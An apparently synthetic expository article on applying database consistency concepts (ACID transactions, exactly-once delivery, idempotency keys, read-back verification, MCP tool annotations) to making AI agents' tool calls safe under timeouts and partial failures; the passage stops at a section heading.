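# Database consistency guarantees as a design basis for safe agent actions

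## Why an agent may not know whether its action took effect

Database consistency guarantees are rules about what can happen to stored data when programs crash, messages go missing or several users write at once. Much of the theory dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers needed it for work such as banking and car rental. Since about 2024, researchers have been applying it to AI agents, which charge cards, send email and deploy software on people's behalf.

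An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes, such as "charge this card $40". Ordinary software called the harness sends the request to a service, keeps the model's context, and in some designs retries a failed call automatically. An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, such as a charge, an email in somebody's inbox, or a new record.

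Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $40 and then email her a receipt. It calls the billing tool, but the harness returns a timeout after thirty seconds without an answer. The agent has to choose its next step without knowing whether the customer was charged.

### One timeout, several possible outcomes

Two quite different accidents can produce that timeout. In a lost request, the message never reaches the billing service. In a lost acknowledgement, the service charges the card and the reply disappears on the way back. With invented timings, they run like this:

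| Time | Lost request | Lost acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Harness sends the charge request | Harness sends the charge request |
| 0.1 s | Network drops the request | Service receives the request |
| 0.3 s | Nothing happens at the service | Service charges the card |
| 0.4 s | Nothing happens at the service | Network drops the reply |
| 30 s | Agent receives a timeout | Agent receives a timeout |
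| Customer has paid | $0 | $40 |

From the caller's side the columns are identical: one request out, thirty seconds of silence, one timeout.

The difficulty is as old as the remote procedure call, which runs a procedure on another machine as though it were local. Birrell and Nelson built a system, described in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984), which guarantees that if a call returns, the server has run the procedure exactly once. If the caller gets an exception instead, the server has run the procedure once or not at all, and the caller doesn't learn which. The caller also can't tell whether the server crashed or the network failed.

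Engineers now call such an exception an indefinite error, as opposed to a definite error, which means that the operation certainly did not happen. Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary*, written with the testing group Jepsen, gives the timeout as its example. After a connection reset or an internal server error, it is also unclear whether the operation happened, according to Microsoft's *Indefinite Failures*, a guide for people who test distributed software. A rejected card number would be a definite error, so the agent could safely try again with a corrected one.

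Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, argue that most frameworks treat a tool's reply as a faithful report of what the tool did. They count a tool as atomic only if its reply fully encodes the change it made, written r ≡ (S → S′), where r is the reply and S and S′ are the states of the world before and after the call. This equivalence fails when an acknowledgement is lost, because S′ contains a $40 charge but r is an error.

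Other outcomes are possible besides a lost request or a lost acknowledgement. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built six simulated services for testing agents under such faults and distinguished five hidden outcomes of a write. For the $40 charge, they are as follows.

- Absent: the service never makes the charge.
- Committed: the service has already made the charge, whatever the agent heard back.
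- Late: the request is still in progress when the harness gives up, and the charge lands afterwards. In one of Li's simulated faults it lands 90 seconds after the agent sent the request.
- Partial: only some of a compound request takes effect. A single charge cannot half happen, but if the agent had sent ten invoices in one batch, the service might have billed five of them.
- Duplicated: the network or a message queue delivers the one request twice, and the customer pays $80.

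In agent systems, a timeout is weak evidence that an action failed. Birrell and Nelson's software kept waiting for as long as the server's machine answered its probes, so it gave up only after a crash or a communication failure. A harness with a fixed thirty-second limit also gives up on a service that is merely slow, and that service may well finish the job afterward.

A service may execute a request twice without returning an error. In Li's tests, the agent receives an ordinary success message when this happens, so it has no reason to investigate.

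Li defines precisely what it means for the caller to see the same thing after a timeout. Two outcomes s and s′ are observation-equivalent for a response o if P(o | s) = P(o | s′) and every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. When the response is a timeout, the outcomes absent, committed and late are observation-equivalent, so no policy can choose its next step by observing the outcome directly. The agent can gather evidence by querying, waiting or asking a person, or it can choose an action that is safe under all three outcomes.

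### Transactions, and two meanings of "consistency"

Within a single database, engineers dealt with this kind of doubt by using transactions. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea to contract law, where parties negotiate and then one act, such as a signature, binds all of them or none. In a computer, a transaction is a group of actions on stored data that either commits, and all its changes persist, or aborts, and none of them do.

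The standard example of a database transaction is a transfer between accounts, which subtracts money from one balance, adds it to the other, and records the change in a history. Haerder and Reuter (1983) used this example in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* to explain the four properties known as ACID.

Atomicity means that the database keeps either all of a transaction's changes or none of them, so it never keeps a transfer's debit without its credit. Consistency means that a committed transaction leaves only results that the application's rules allow. Isolation hides a transaction's intermediate steps from concurrent transactions, so none of them can act on a balance that the database may still roll back. Durability means that committed results survive any later malfunction.

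Haerder and Reuter's definition of atomicity also requires that, whatever happens, the user know which state he or she is in. Later summaries often omit this requirement. The agent whose request timed out does not have this knowledge. Even if the billing service runs a fully ACID database, the agent is outside that database and did not receive the outcome over the network.

The service's ACID properties do not prevent a double charge. If the agent repeats its request after a lost acknowledgement, the database processes two valid $40 transactions and commits both. The customer pays $80, even though every ACID property holds. The database would reject the second charge only if the service's designers had given it a rule such as "one charge per invoice" and the request included an invoice number.

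The agent usually cannot wrap the charge and the receipt in one transaction either, because the card processor and the email provider are separate businesses with separate databases. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a local transaction cannot make an uncooperative remote service atomic. Sending the receipt also cannot be undone once it reaches the customer's inbox. Gray called such actions "real", and his examples involved cash dispensers and airplane wings. His remedy for a committed mistake was another transaction that compensates for it, as a refund does for a charge.

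Database researchers and distributed systems researchers use the word "consistency" for different things. In ACID, it concerns the application's rules, such as no receipt without a charge and no negative stock. In distributed systems, it concerns what a program may observe when it reads data that it or someone else has written, which matters as soon as a service keeps copies of its data on several machines. Shapiro and Sutra (2018), in *Database consistency models*, note that database researchers call roughly the same idea "isolation", and *A Unified, Practical, and Understandable Summary of Non-transactional Consistency Levels* (2024) makes the same distinction. The CAP theorem, which is about what a data store must give up when its network splits, uses "consistency" in the distributed systems sense, and Kleppmann (2015), in *Please stop calling databases CP or AP*, warns that the C in CAP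 has nothing to do with the C in ACID.

Distributed systems can offer different levels of consistency. The strongest is strict serialisability, under which every read returns the last value written in real time and each transaction takes effect all at once. Shapiro and Sutra observe that large-scale stores rarely provide it, with Google's Spanner as the notable exception. Eventual consistency is much weaker. It guarantees that clients will end up seeing the same state if all writing stops, but sets no deadline. Read-your-writes consistency falls between the two and guarantees that after a process writes something, its own later reads show it.

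Suppose the agent asks the billing service for a list of recent charges after its timeout. If the service is only eventually consistent, the list may be empty even though the card has already been charged. The service can be following all its accounting rules, and so be consistent in the ACID sense, while its answer misleads the agent. Conversely, a store can show every write immediately and still break those rules, for example by recording a double charge.

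### Delivering a message once and having an effect once

Engineers use three terms to describe how a messaging system behaves under failure. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees*, the documentation for a widely used message-streaming system, defines them in terms of message delivery. Under at-most-once delivery, the system may lose a message but never redelivers it. Under at-least-once delivery, the system never loses a message but may deliver it several times. Under exactly-once delivery, the system neither loses nor repeats a message. Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* applies the same terms to the number of times a remote procedure ran. The number of deliveries can differ from the number of executions, and the remedy for the agent's problem depends on that difference.

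A network that can lose messages cannot guarantee exactly-once delivery. If the sender receives no acknowledgement, it must either resend the message, which may deliver it twice, or stop, which may leave it undelivered. Acknowledging the acknowledgement does not help, because the network can lose that message too.

The classic form of the argument is the two generals problem, which Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published in 1975 with gangsters in place of generals. Two armies must attack a city at the same hour or lose, and their generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Suppose some fixed exchange of messages were enough to make both attack. If the enemy had captured the last messenger to get through, the general who sent him would have noticed no difference and would still have attacked. The other general must therefore be willing to attack without that message,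 so the plan doesn't need it. The same reasoning removes each earlier message until none remain, but two generals who never communicate cannot agree on an hour. Dahlin, in lecture notes for a computer systems course, applies the result to moving $100 between accounts on different machines, and points out that it holds even if every message gets through in the end.

The charge is an easier problem than the attack because it only has to happen once, at some time, and the agent and the service don't need to be certain of it at the same instant. The agent can therefore attach an identifier to the request and resend it with the same identifier until a reply arrives. The service looks up the identifier each time. If it is new, the service makes the charge and records the result. Otherwise, the service returns the recorded result without charging again, so the customer pays $40 once even if the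 request arrives five times. Confluent describes Kafka doing this for messages, with a sequence number that lets the receiving server discard repeats.

For this scheme to work, one of the attempts and a reply must eventually get through. Otherwise the service can still avoid duplicates but cannot ensure that the charge happens. Both sides must also keep records that survive a crash. In Princeton lecture slides on remote call failures, the client saves its pending requests to disk so that it can replay them with the same identifiers after a restart, and the server logs the results of completed calls. *The impossibility of implementing reliable communication in the face of crashes* (Fekete, Lynch and colleagues, 1993) proves that no protocol can reliably carry messages over an unreliable link if a crash erases the protocol's memory. The slides also describe a cash machine told to dispense $100.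 If the machine crashes between handing over the notes and writing its log, the log cannot show whether the customer has the money.

The identifier must also be assigned at the application level. Birrell and Nelson's software already numbered its calls and discarded repeated packets, and agents' network connections do something similar, but this catches only copies of a single call. When an agent reads "timeout" and writes a new tool call for $40, the network software gives that call a new number and lets it pass. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes the same problem with people. A user who gets no response from a computer logs in again, and the network handles the second login as a new message. Only the application can recognise it as a repeat. The paper makes the same argument about acknowledgements. A network can confirm that it delivered a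 message, but the sender needs confirmation that the requested action was done, and only the application that acted can provide it.

### What guessing costs

A cautious reader may wonder whether timeouts are common enough to matter. An illustration with assumed rates gives a sense of scale. Let 1% of writes time out, and suppose that in half of those cases the service had already committed the effect. An agent that always retries will then duplicate 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of its writes. Over a run of 100 writes, if the failures are independent and every retry succeeds, the chance of at least one duplicate is

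1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

An agent that retries after a timeout would therefore leave somebody with a second charge, a second email or a second deployment in about two runs in five. An agent that never retries does no better by this measure, because it leaves 0.5% of its writes undone and about 39% of runs have something missing. These figures optimistically assume that the other half of the timed-out requests never take effect. If some of them are only delayed, the agent that retries duplicates those as well.

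There are two broad ways to do better than guess. One is for engineers to build the guarantee into the tools and the harness, for example with an idempotency key, the usual name for the kind of identifier described above. This works however careless the model is, but the owner of the service has to support it, and many services do not. The other is to train the model to check the outside world before it repeats an action or reports success. This requires no change to a service that already lets callers look up past actions. However, it is weak when the outcome is late, because while the $40 charge is still in progress, a query for it returns the same empty list as it would if the request had never arrived.

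## Recording what each tool can guarantee

Without guarantees from a tool, an agent can only guess at the tool's effects. The first step is therefore to record those guarantees in a tool contract before any agent gets the tool. The contract should answer six questions.

- Is it safe to repeat a call?
- Does the tool accept an idempotency key?
- Which query shows the outcome, and with what visibility lag? The lag is the time between an effect taking place and a query being able to show it.
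- Can the harness stage the effect, meaning prepare it without releasing it?
- Is there a compensating action, and what does it cost?
- Which other effects does this one conflict with?

A convenient shorthand for the answers is an effect class.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The call changes nothing | Looking up an invoice |
| Naturally idempotent | A repeat changes nothing further, even without a key | Setting a delivery address |
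| Reversible | A later call restores the earlier state in full | Adding a label to a support ticket |
| Reversible at a cost | A later call offsets the effect, but somebody loses money or time | Charging a card, if the processor keeps its fee after a refund |
| Deferrable | The service can prepare the effect and release it later | Writing an email that waits as a draft |
| Irreversible | No later call removes the effect | Sending the email |

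The classes overlap. Setting an address is also reversible if somebody kept the old one, and many irreversible effects are deferrable until they are released.

Classifying a tool means considering everything it changes. Munjal, in slides for a developers' summit, lists emails, automatic notifications to other programs, audit entries and usage meters as effects that a repeated call must not duplicate. A tool that marks an order "shipped" is not idempotent if it also emails the customer on every call, even though the status change itself is naturally idempotent.

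*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a company system that keeps such records for 85 tools. Each tool has a descriptor that lists its mode (read, write, or "commit" for irreversible or wide-reaching effects), its risk level, the fields that make up its idempotency key, and the steps it supports, such as previewing an action or verifying the result. This covers about half of the six questions, but the descriptor has no field for visibility lag, compensation or conflicts.

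### Why one scale of reversibility is not enough

A single rating from "harmless" to "irreversible" cannot replace the contract, because idempotence and commutativity are independent properties. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the examples of an increment, which commutes but is not idempotent, and a delete, which is idempotent but does not commute.

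Write f(s) for the state of the world after operation f runs in state s. Then:

- f is idempotent if f(f(s)) = f(s);
- f and g commute if f(g(s)) = g(f(s)), so their order does not matter;
- g undoes f if g(f(s)) = s.

Adding 5 loyalty points commutes with adding 3, since the customer gains 8 in either order, and subtracting 5 undoes it. But running the 5-point addition twice adds 10. Deleting a customer record twice has the same result as deleting it once, but the deletion can't be undone without a backup. It also doesn't commute with creating the record, because the record remains only if the creation runs last. On a scale of reversibility, the addition therefore ranks as safer than the deletion, even though blindly retrying the addition corrupts the balance and immediately retrying the deletion does no harm.

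Idempotence only guarantees that an immediate repeat is safe. Suppose an agent sets a delivery address to 12 Elm Street and gets a timeout, although the change went through. The customer then corrects the address to 14 Elm Street. If the agent now retries, it overwrites the correction. The agent's update f is still idempotent, but the customer's update g came between the two attempts, so the result is f(g(f(s))) rather than f(f(s)), and f and g do not commute. An entry of "repeats are safe" therefore needs the condition that nobody else has changed the record in between.

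Trofimov and Novikov use five dimensions: idempotence, invertibility, commutativity, determinism, and control over when an effect becomes visible outside. Commutativity is hard to record because it is a property of a pair of operations and can depend on the state. Two withdrawals of $60 commute if the account holds $120, but if it holds $100, only the first succeeds, so the order matters. Determinism matters because some tools contain a language model. If such a tool writes and sends a reply to a complaint, repeating the call may send two contradictory emails instead of two copies of the same one.

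### Eight ways for the outside world to end up wrong

To work out what a contract must contain, Trofimov and Novikov start from the ways in which a task can go wrong even though every tool works as designed. In their model, a history of a task keeps events in the world apart from what the harness observes. The lost acknowledgement of the $40 charge looks like this:

```
attempt(a1, charge)      the harness sends the request
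externalize(a1, e1)      the service charges the card
observe(a1, unknown)     the harness gets a timeout
```

An observation can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". "Unknown" describes only the harness's information, since an effect such as a charge has either happened or not. An effect survives if it happened and nothing has neutralised it. The task ends when the harness either commits it, marking all its required effects as having happened, or aborts it. A run is safe if the surviving effects are consistent with that commit or abort.

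Checking each call separately does not establish this. In one of their examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is €100 over budget, so the agent aborts the trip. It can cancel the hotel but not the non-refundable flight.

The catalogue has eight such anomalies.

| Anomaly | Example | Capability needed to exclude it |
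|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | After a timeout, the agent pays an invoice a second time | Recognition of repeats of one logical operation |
| Missing effect | The harness assumes that a timed-out payment worked and closes an unpaid order | An authoritative outcome, and a way to commit several effects together |
| Orphaned compensation | The harness refunds a timed-out payment without knowing whether it happened | A way to settle the outcome before compensating |
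| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons a trip but cannot recover the price of the flight | Staging, or a compensating action that works |
| Premature effect | The agent sends a job offer and the company then refuses approval | A preview, or a provisional hold that expires |
| Contaminated speculation | One branch of a task sends invitations naming a room that another branch reserved and then released | Stable identifiers for tracking what depends on what, and control over when to commit |
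| Conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates to one file | A statement of which operations commute, or a mediator that orders them |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who can see the effect, and when |

Trofimov and Novikov derived the last column by asking whether the harness could distinguish the bad history from a safe one. If it cannot, the tool has to supply more evidence. If the anomaly could still happen when the harness knows all the facts, the harness also needs some control over when effects occur or some coordination with other agents.

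Duplicated effects, missing effects and orphaned compensations all begin when a harness doesn't know whether a request took effect. It risks the first by sending the request again, the second by carrying on as if it had worked, and the third by trying to reverse it. Compensating without knowing the outcome counts as a violation even if the payment turns out to have happened. A refund tool avoids this problem if it looks up the original payment and pays out only if it finds one. In a classical distributed database, the participants run a recovery protocol that resolves unknown outcomes. An outside billing service runs no such protocol with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool offers a way to resolve it.

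Residue, premature effects and contaminated speculation come from the structure of a single task. Contaminated speculation is similar to a dirty read, in which one transaction reads data that another later rolls back. The other two anomalies involve someone outside the task, either another agent changing the same thing or a person or company reacting to what they saw.

A harness does not have to exclude all eight. Trofimov and Novikov define four guarantee profiles, each a promise to exclude certain anomalies:

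- an unknown-safe system excludes duplicated effects, missing effects and orphaned compensations;
- a compensation-safe system excludes residue, assuming that compensations are correct and succeed;
- a speculation-safe system excludes premature effects and contamination;
- an externally mediated system excludes conflicts and phantom compensations, where the tools allow mediation.

Sending an offer early and withdrawing it later violates the speculation-safe profile but not the weaker compensation-safe one. For some tasks, compensation-safe is the best profile available. For example, an agent negotiating a price cannot learn the other side's answer without making an offer, so it cannot delay every effect until the end.

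Trofimov and Novikov conjecture, but have not proved, that every loss of control their model can represent falls under one of these headings. They leave out security violations, planning mistakes such as booking the wrong city, and errors in the contracts themselves. They compared six recent agent systems with the catalogue and found that none covered all of it. Contract errors matter in practice because the coverage they did find depended on declarations that each system's engineers had written for their own tools. Atomix, for example, holds effects back until a task can commit, but a tool wrongly declared repeatable would undermine the guarantee.

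### What no harness can guarantee on its own

If a tool is a black box, better software around the agent can help only to a limited extent. Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits, which they support with arguments from their definitions but have not yet proved formally.

- Without some way to establish one authoritative outcome, no procedure can both finish the task after an ambiguous call and remain unknown-safe and compensation-safe. Retrying the $40 charge risks a duplicate, committing risks a missing payment, refunding risks a refund for nothing, and aborting without a refund risks leaving the charge in place. Waiting avoids all four, but then the task never ends.
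- If two irreversible effects do not commute and nothing ordered them, there is no general way to repair the conflict. Undoing both and reapplying them in order would work, but neither can be undone.
- Compensation cannot reach an outsider's reaction. Withdrawing an offer does not return the materials that a supplier bought because of it.
- A harness cannot release irreversible effects on several tools, such as the charge and the receipt, as one unit, because it may crash between them. Avoiding this requires every service involved to support a "prepare" step and a "commit" step.

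The first limit is the easiest for contracts to remove, because a key, a status query or a lasting acknowledgement from the service is enough.

### What the Model Context Protocol declares

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface for connecting agents to tools. A program called an MCP server provides the tools, and a client inside the harness fetches the list of tools and calls them. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool.

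| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if absent |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite things as well as add them | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

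A client that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as dangerous. But annotations are optional, and nothing enforces them. A server can annotate a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files, as the protocol's maintainers point out in a Model Context Protocol post (2026). The specification therefore requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

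The same post proposes a test for new annotations. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, it is a contract rather than a hint, and belongs in software that can enforce it. Yet the post also says `idempotentHint` can be used to tell whether a call is "safe to retry on failure". A client that relies on a false hint to retry a payment can charge someone twice, so by the maintainers' test this use needs a contract.

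Even an accurate `idempotentHint` gives the harness too little information. Two $40 charges with identical arguments may be a mistaken repeat or two purchases, so the correct value for a plain charging tool is "false". If the billing service adds a key to the tool's arguments, the value can be "true", because calls with identical arguments carry the same key. But the hint doesn't identify which argument is the key. If the model generates a new key when it retries, the arguments differ and the hint no longer applies. In *wip*, a draft change to the protocol, MarlzRana (2026) noted that there was no standard way to pass a key and proposed a parameter for it. The proposal was closed without being adopted.

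Trofimov and Novikov checked the annotations against the capabilities in their catalogue. They rated recognition of repeats as "limited" and found no way to express any of the other seven. A developer can still explain a tool's guarantees in its description or argument list, but every harness then needs separate handling for each tool.

### A census of 98,291 tools

Trofimov and Novikov also measured how server developers use the four annotations. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded 9,454 with no remote address, because examining those would have meant running other people's software. They asked each of the remaining 9,234 for its list of tools, without calling any. About half (4,838) returned at least one tool, and almost all the others failed to connect. The survey collected 98,291 tools, with a median of 11 per server.

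Of all the tools, 74.0% had at least one annotation and 61.7% had all four. Much of this comes from a single publisher, which supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and set all four annotations on every one.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No annotation | 26.0% | 47.2% |
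| `destructiveHint` set on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive, and not marked read-only | 3.1% | 3.2% |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only for tools that can change something. Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of all tools, mostly ones they had also marked read-only. The most common combination, on 39.9% of tools, was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. For those tools, the "idempotent" label doesn't help an agent decide whether to retry a write.

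The census covers only declared annotations. A payment tool with no annotations may still discard repeated calls, but a harness that relies on annotations cannot detect this. Servers that run on a user's own machine, or that did not answer, may also differ from the ones counted.

### The newest specification

The newest Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification came out on 28 July 2026, the day after the census. The project's Python library, whose types follow that version, has the same four hints with the same defaults. Other changes in the specification make contracts more important.

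Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol let a client reconnect after a broken connection and collect the messages it had missed. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes this feature. If the stream carrying a reply breaks, the client loses that request and must issue it again with a new request ID, so the server can't use the ID to recognize the repeat. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but it doesn't have to undo what it has already done. If a tool charges a card and the acknowledgement is lost, a client that reissues the request as required will therefore charge the card again, unless the tool has its own protection against repeats.

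MCP's tasks feature is a partial remedy for slow operations. It lets a server reply at once with an identifier, which the client uses to check on the work. This helps when a commit is late. But Trofimov and Novikov observe that the reply carrying the identifier can also be lost, which leaves the client unsure what happened to the request that started the task. The July release moved tasks from the core protocol to an optional extension, and Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, plan to develop the extension until it can return to the core.

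An interest group is considering the future of annotations. Its initial agenda, in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, covers preflight checks, trust and sensitivity labels, a broader set of annotations, and model preferences, but does not mention idempotency keys or compensation. The next specification is due on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026). For now, whoever connects an agent to a tool has to write the contract by hand.

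### A contract filled in

The table below does this for five tools at an imaginary company. The details are invented, and real services differ.

| | Charge a card | Refund a charge | Send an email | Insert ten records | Deploy version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect class | Reversible at a cost, deferrable | Irreversible | Irreversible, deferrable | Reversible | Naturally idempotent, reversible at a cost |
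| Safe to repeat without a key? | No | Only a full refund | No | No | Yes, if nobody has deployed since |
| Accepts a key? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Query for the outcome | Charges by invoice number | Refunds by charge number | Search of sent mail | Records by order number | Version now running |
| Visibility lag | Up to 5 seconds | Up to 5 seconds | Unknown | None | Up to 3 minutes |
| Staging | Reserve the money, collect it later | None | Save a draft | None | Install on servers without traffic |
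| Compensation | Refund, minus a $1.50 fee | None without the customer's consent | Send a correction | Delete the new records | Redeploy version 7 |
| Conflicts with | Other charges for the invoice | Other refunds of the charge | Changes to the order it describes | Edits to the same orders | Any other deployment of the service |

Several entries depend on the arguments of the call. The billing service rejects any refund that would bring the total above the original charge, so repeating a full refund of a $40 charge fails harmlessly, but a $10 refund of the same charge could go through four times. "Deploy version 8" is idempotent, but "deploy the latest version" is not, because the latest version may change between attempts. Even "deploy version 8" is unsafe to repeat if a colleague has since found a fault in it and rolled back to version 7, because the retry would bring the fault back.

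The outcome query for the batch has to return the records themselves, because a count can mislead. If two attempts at a ten-record batch each insert only the first five records, the database holds ten records, but five are duplicates and five are missing.

The lag for sent mail is "unknown" because nobody at the company has measured it. Trofimov and Novikov recommend keeping established, assumed and unknown properties separate, since acting on an assumption is itself a way to fail. After a timeout, the agent can resend the charge with its key, but it has no key for the email. Because the lag is unknown, an empty search of the sent folder might mean only that the folder is slow to update. The safer course is to have the agent save a draft, let the harness send it once, and ask a person if that send times out.

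## Reading back the result of an action

After a write, the agent or the harness can do a read-back, which is a query to the service to check whether the intended effect is present. A read-back relies on two entries in the tool contract, one for the query that shows the outcome and one for the visibility lag.

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files because Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, didn't check the result of a command. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which draws on Gupta's own report, describes how the agent tried to create a folder and failed, then continued as if the folder existed. Its move commands overwrote all but one of the files. A move command may treat the name of a missing destination folder as a new file name, so that each file replaces the one before it, which would explain the loss. Listing the parent directory after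 the first command would have shown that the folder was missing before any files were overwritten.

### The procedure

For the $40 charge, with an invented invoice number, the procedure has five steps.

1. State the postcondition: "the billing service holds exactly one charge for invoice 1042, and it is for $40".
2. Send the write, and record the time.
3. Query a source that can show the write.
4. Classify the answer as true, false or unknown.
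5. Stop, retry, wait or ask a person.

The postcondition comes first so that the harness can test it before acting. If a colleague has already charged invoice 1042, the test will show this before the agent charges it again. The postcondition needs the invoice number because a $40 charge from last month would satisfy "the customer has paid $40".

Mansoor and colleagues built a version of this procedure into a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool call. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a verifier, which may read a database directly, poll the service repeatedly, or have a language model interpret unstructured text. The verifier only reads, so running it again is harmless.

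The verifier must be able to return "unknown" as well as true or false, because an empty result can mean either that the effect is absent or that it isn't visible yet.

| Answer | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| True | One $40 charge for invoice 1042 | Stop, and go on to the receipt |
| False | No charge, and too late for one to appear | Retry |
| Unknown | No charge so far, or the query itself failed | Wait and query again, then ask a person |

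When the wrapper runs out of attempts, it returns "failure" to the model, even if the last answer was "unknown". The model may then reasonably charge the card again. Returning "unknown" in that case would be safer.

### Why existence is not enough

One of Mansoor and colleagues' test tasks is to record an invoice. Suppose the service creates the row for invoice 1042 and then fails before filling in the amount. Two possible postconditions give opposite answers:

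- row exists → true;
- row exists ∧ row.invoice_id = 1042 ∧ row.amount = 40 → false.

With the first check, the agent stops and leaves an invoice without an amount. The second check catches the partial write. The agent should then fill in the missing amount rather than repeat the whole operation, which could add a second row. Likewise, if half a batch has gone through, it should send only the missing records.

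Software can't work out the full postcondition from the tool call alone, so somebody who knows the task has to write it and can easily leave something out. Mansoor and colleagues' other task is to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message. The postcondition they print requires an active status and an activation time but doesn't mention the message, so the check would pass even if the customer received three welcome messages.

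Adding a count fixes this but creates a new hazard. If the postcondition requires exactly one message and the customer has received two, the check returns false, and a wrapper that retries on every "false" would send a third. The verifier therefore has to return what it found as well as whether the postcondition holds, so that the wrapper retries only when the effect is absent.

### Why a success reply is weaker evidence than the resulting state

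Reading back only after errors is risky because a tool may report success when the result is wrong. Saltzer and colleagues illustrate this with a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk may return wrong data, software may garble a block while moving it between areas of memory, the network may lose a packet, and either machine may crash partway. Reinforcing every step separately takes a lot of work, and the programmer doesn't control all the steps.

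The alternative is to check the result. Once computer B has stored the file, its program reads the file back from the disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if the file's contents change. It sends the checksum to computer A, where the program compares it with the checksum of the original and declares the transfer complete only if the two match. According to the end-to-end argument, only the application at the ends of the chain can establish that the whole job is done, whatever guarantees the parts in between offer.

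"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at MIT. Gateways between local networks checked every packet on each hop, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But the data was unprotected while stored in a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

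A success reply to an agent has the same limitation, because it confirms only what its sender did. If a message queue replies that it has accepted the charge request, the card may not have been charged yet. A reply from the billing service after it has committed the charge is much better evidence, though a service can return a success code for a batch that it only partly completed. Mansoor and colleagues' algorithm doesn't catch this case, because it accepts a reported success without running the verifier. For writes where an error would be serious, the harness should read back the result even after a reported success.

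Checks at lower levels still save time. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one message in a hundred. If losses are independent, a file of 100 packets arrives whole with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so without retries inside the network, most transfers would fail the final check and have to start again.

### Choosing a source that can show the write

The query also has to reach a source that can show the write. A strongly consistent source reflects every write that completed before the query, but an empty answer from an eventually consistent one is weak evidence that the write failed until the visibility lag has passed. In Li's simulations of lost acknowledgements, among episodes in which the agent read back before resending the write, the duplicate rate was 13.4% with eventually consistent queries and 0.8% with strongly consistent ones.

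Read-your-writes consistency seems to be the guarantee an agent needs when it reads back the result of an action. *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data* (Terry, Demers and colleagues, 1994) proposed it for a storage system at Xerox PARC whose servers each held a full copy of the data and exchanged updates lazily. Users of an earlier Xerox system with the same design sometimes changed a password, typed the new one and got "invalid password" because their login went to a server that hadn't yet received the change. A blog post, *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* (2014), describes a case closer to the agent's problem, in which someone who posts a message and can't see it afterwards may post it again.

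Terry and colleagues define a session as the sequence of reads and writes an application performs. Let DB(S, t) be the writes server S has received by time t. The guarantee is that if read R follows write W in the same session, and server S performs R at time t, then W ∈ DB(S, t).

To enforce this, a program called the session manager keeps a list of identifiers, one for each write in the session. Before each read, it looks for a server that has received every write on the list. If it can't find one, it reports to the application that it can't provide the guarantee. An agent should treat that report as "unknown".

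The guarantee applies only within a single session. Jepsen's *Read Your Writes* notes that it does not cover reads by a different process. If the harness sends the charge and a separate program checks it over its own connection, that program may read an older copy of the data.

A lost acknowledgement can also break the read-your-writes guarantee. In Terry and colleagues' implementation, the server that accepts a write returns the write's identifier to the session manager, which adds it to a list of the session's writes. If that reply never arrives, the write is missing from the list, and the manager may then read from a server that lacks it. An agent therefore can't rely on the guarantee when it reads back to check whether an unacknowledged write succeeded.

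Search indexes can lag behind a service's main records because the service updates them separately. In its *Search* documentation, the payment company Stripe tells developers not to search for a charge right after making it. New data normally becomes searchable in under a minute, but Stripe's *Search charges* says the index can run up to an hour behind during outages. Stripe recommends using its list queries instead, since they don't have the delay.

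Chargebee, another billing company, gives different advice in *Read consistency*, which promises strong consistency for retrieving a single record but only eventual consistency for lists. The engineer who writes the tool contract therefore has to look up each service's rule. Retrieving a record usually requires its ID. If the service assigns the ID and the reply containing it is lost, the agent can check only the list. The caller can avoid this by choosing the ID in advance, if the service allows it.

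### What the wrapper achieved

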